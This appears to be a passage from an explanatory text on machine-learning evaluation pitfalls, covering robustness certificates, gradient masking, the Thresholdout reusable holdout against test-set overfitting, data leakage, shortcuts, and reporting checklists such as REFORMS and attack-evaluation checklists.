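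### What a guarantee leaves uncovered

A certificate of robustness avoids the search altogether, and the two-pixel cat model shows how. Its score is 10 · (x₁ − x₂), and it answers "cat" when the score is positive. An attacker with budget ε can lower the first pixel to x₁ − ε at most and raise the second to x₂ + ε, so

lowest possible score = 10 · (x₁ − x₂ − 2ε)

For the picture (0.56, 0.53) and a budget of 0.01, the lowest score is 0.1, which is positive, so no allowed change can alter the answer. With a budget of 0.04, the lowest score is −0.5, so there is no certificate.

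If the defender adds rounding, PGD fails, but the calculation still works. With a budget of 0.04, the first pixel could round to 0.5 and the second to 0.6, which gives a score of −1 and again no certificate. The calculation bounds the model's output without using its gradient, so certified accuracy remains a lower bound on robust accuracy that masking cannot inflate. In a real network, the bounds usually become looser from layer to layer, which can put certified accuracy far below the true robust accuracy.

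A certificate covers only changes within the budget, and certified accuracy is still an average over test pictures. Training pictures that leak into the test set can therefore inflate certified accuracy, perhaps greatly, because adversarial training works much better on training pictures than on new ones.

Certificates help even less with shortcuts, because they prove that a classifier's answer is stable but don't show what it depends on. A classifier that recognizes cows by large areas of grass may be very hard to fool with pixel changes of 8/255, since they barely alter the grass. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' networks were robust for the same reason when the added pattern was too strong for an attacker to erase.

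*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) offers a guarantee for accuracy, but against a different problem, in which researchers fit their models to a test set by consulting it many times. The paper first demonstrates the danger with 10,000 training rows, 10,000 test rows and 10,000 columns of random numbers. The labels were also random, so no classifier could truly be more than 50% accurate.

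An analyst keeps the columns whose correlation with the labels has the same sign in both sets and is at least one standard deviation from zero in each. About one useless column in twenty passes by chance. The analyst then predicts each row's label by a vote of the 500 strongest columns. Each of these columns correlates slightly with the labels in this particular test set, and together they are more than 63% accurate on both sets.

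The team's *reusable holdout* (a holdout is a test set) stands between the analyst and the test data. For each question, such as how accurate a classifier is, its main algorithm, Thresholdout, does the following:

1. It calculates the answer on the training set and on the test set.
2. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that the two are close.
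3. Otherwise, it returns the test answer with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The analyst learns too little about individual test rows to fit a model to them. For a large enough test set, Dwork and colleagues prove that

P(some answer is wrong by τ or more) ≤ β

for any chosen error τ and probability β, until the budget runs out. The required size grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but roughly with the square root of the budget. In the experiment, the algorithm prevented the false 63%, although the team used looser settings than the proof requires.

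ImageNet may not have needed this protection. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers mostly build on models that clearly beat earlier ones, which limits how much they learn from the test set. They also suggest that the models researchers try may be too similar to overfit it. Dwork and colleagues' analyst, by contrast, used a test set to judge each of 10,000 columns.

The proof for Thresholdout assumes that the test rows are independent draws from one distribution and that the analyst sees them only through the algorithm. Duplicates of training rows violate these assumptions, so the reusable holdout prevents one kind of leak but not others. It also doesn't correct for shortcuts. For the invented classifier, a perfect reusable holdout with no copied images would give 80%, because that is the correct average for images with typical backgrounds. If the team used it to measure how often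 the weak attack fails, it would give the correct figure of 60%.

### Checklists, code and weights

Neither guarantee addresses shortcuts, so readers must rely on what researchers disclose about their data and claims. Kapoor and Narayanan propose *model info sheets*, which contain 21 questions based on their eight types of leakage. Researchers have to argue, for instance, that each input would be legitimate in the intended use. *REFORMS* is broader, with 32 items in eight groups. Three items concern leakage. In others, researchers state which population the claim is about, why the data represent it, and what evidence there is that the result holds elsewhere. Their answers can lead readers to suspect a shortcut, but no item covers which cues the model uses.

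None of the 32 items concerns attacks. Kapoor and colleagues exclude research whose aim is to improve machine-learning methods, which would cover most papers on defenses. The recurring lessons in Tramèr and colleagues' study can serve as a checklist for those papers:

- Does the attack include every part of the defense, and does it concentrate on the parts that matter most?
- Does a higher value of the attack's loss always mean that the attack is closer to success?
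- Did the evaluators try other ways of maximizing that loss, including some that need no gradients?
- If the defense uses adversarial training, was the training attack itself strong?

A leakage checklist covers what information could have reached the model, and an attack checklist covers what the evaluators tried, so a perfect answer to one is no evidence about the other. Both depend on researchers knowing their own mistakes, and outsiders with access to the materials can often find errors the researchers missed.

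| Artifact | What data and code can reveal | What the model's weights can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | Duplicates, faulty splits, illegitimate inputs | Test items that a language model can recite |
| Shortcuts | Cues that predict the answer | Whether the model relies on them |
| Gradient masking | How the defense works, and errors in the original attack | Changes that fool the model |

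For leakage, the data and the processing code are usually more useful than the weights. The leaks in the civil war papers, for example, were in the code. Language models are an exception, because outsiders rarely get the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* needed only public base models.

A critic who suspects a shortcut needs to run the model on altered inputs, and access through a website may be enough. For gradient masking, the code and weights matter most. Tramèr and colleagues could obtain the code for all 13 defenses, and for one complicated defense they found reading the code more useful than following the theory behind it.

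Promises to share materials later are unreliable. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had offered to share their data on request, which found that 93% of those authors did not share it. Having the materials may not be enough to reproduce a result. For a special issue on predicting children's lives, two editors spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of 12 papers and succeeded with seven.

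Publishing everything would include the test set, which would then no longer protect against leakage. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, keeps its questions private and discusses how this limits reproducibility. Zhang and colleagues promised to release their evaluation code for GSM1k, and to publish the problems once three open models of different origins reached 95% or in June 2025, whichever came first.
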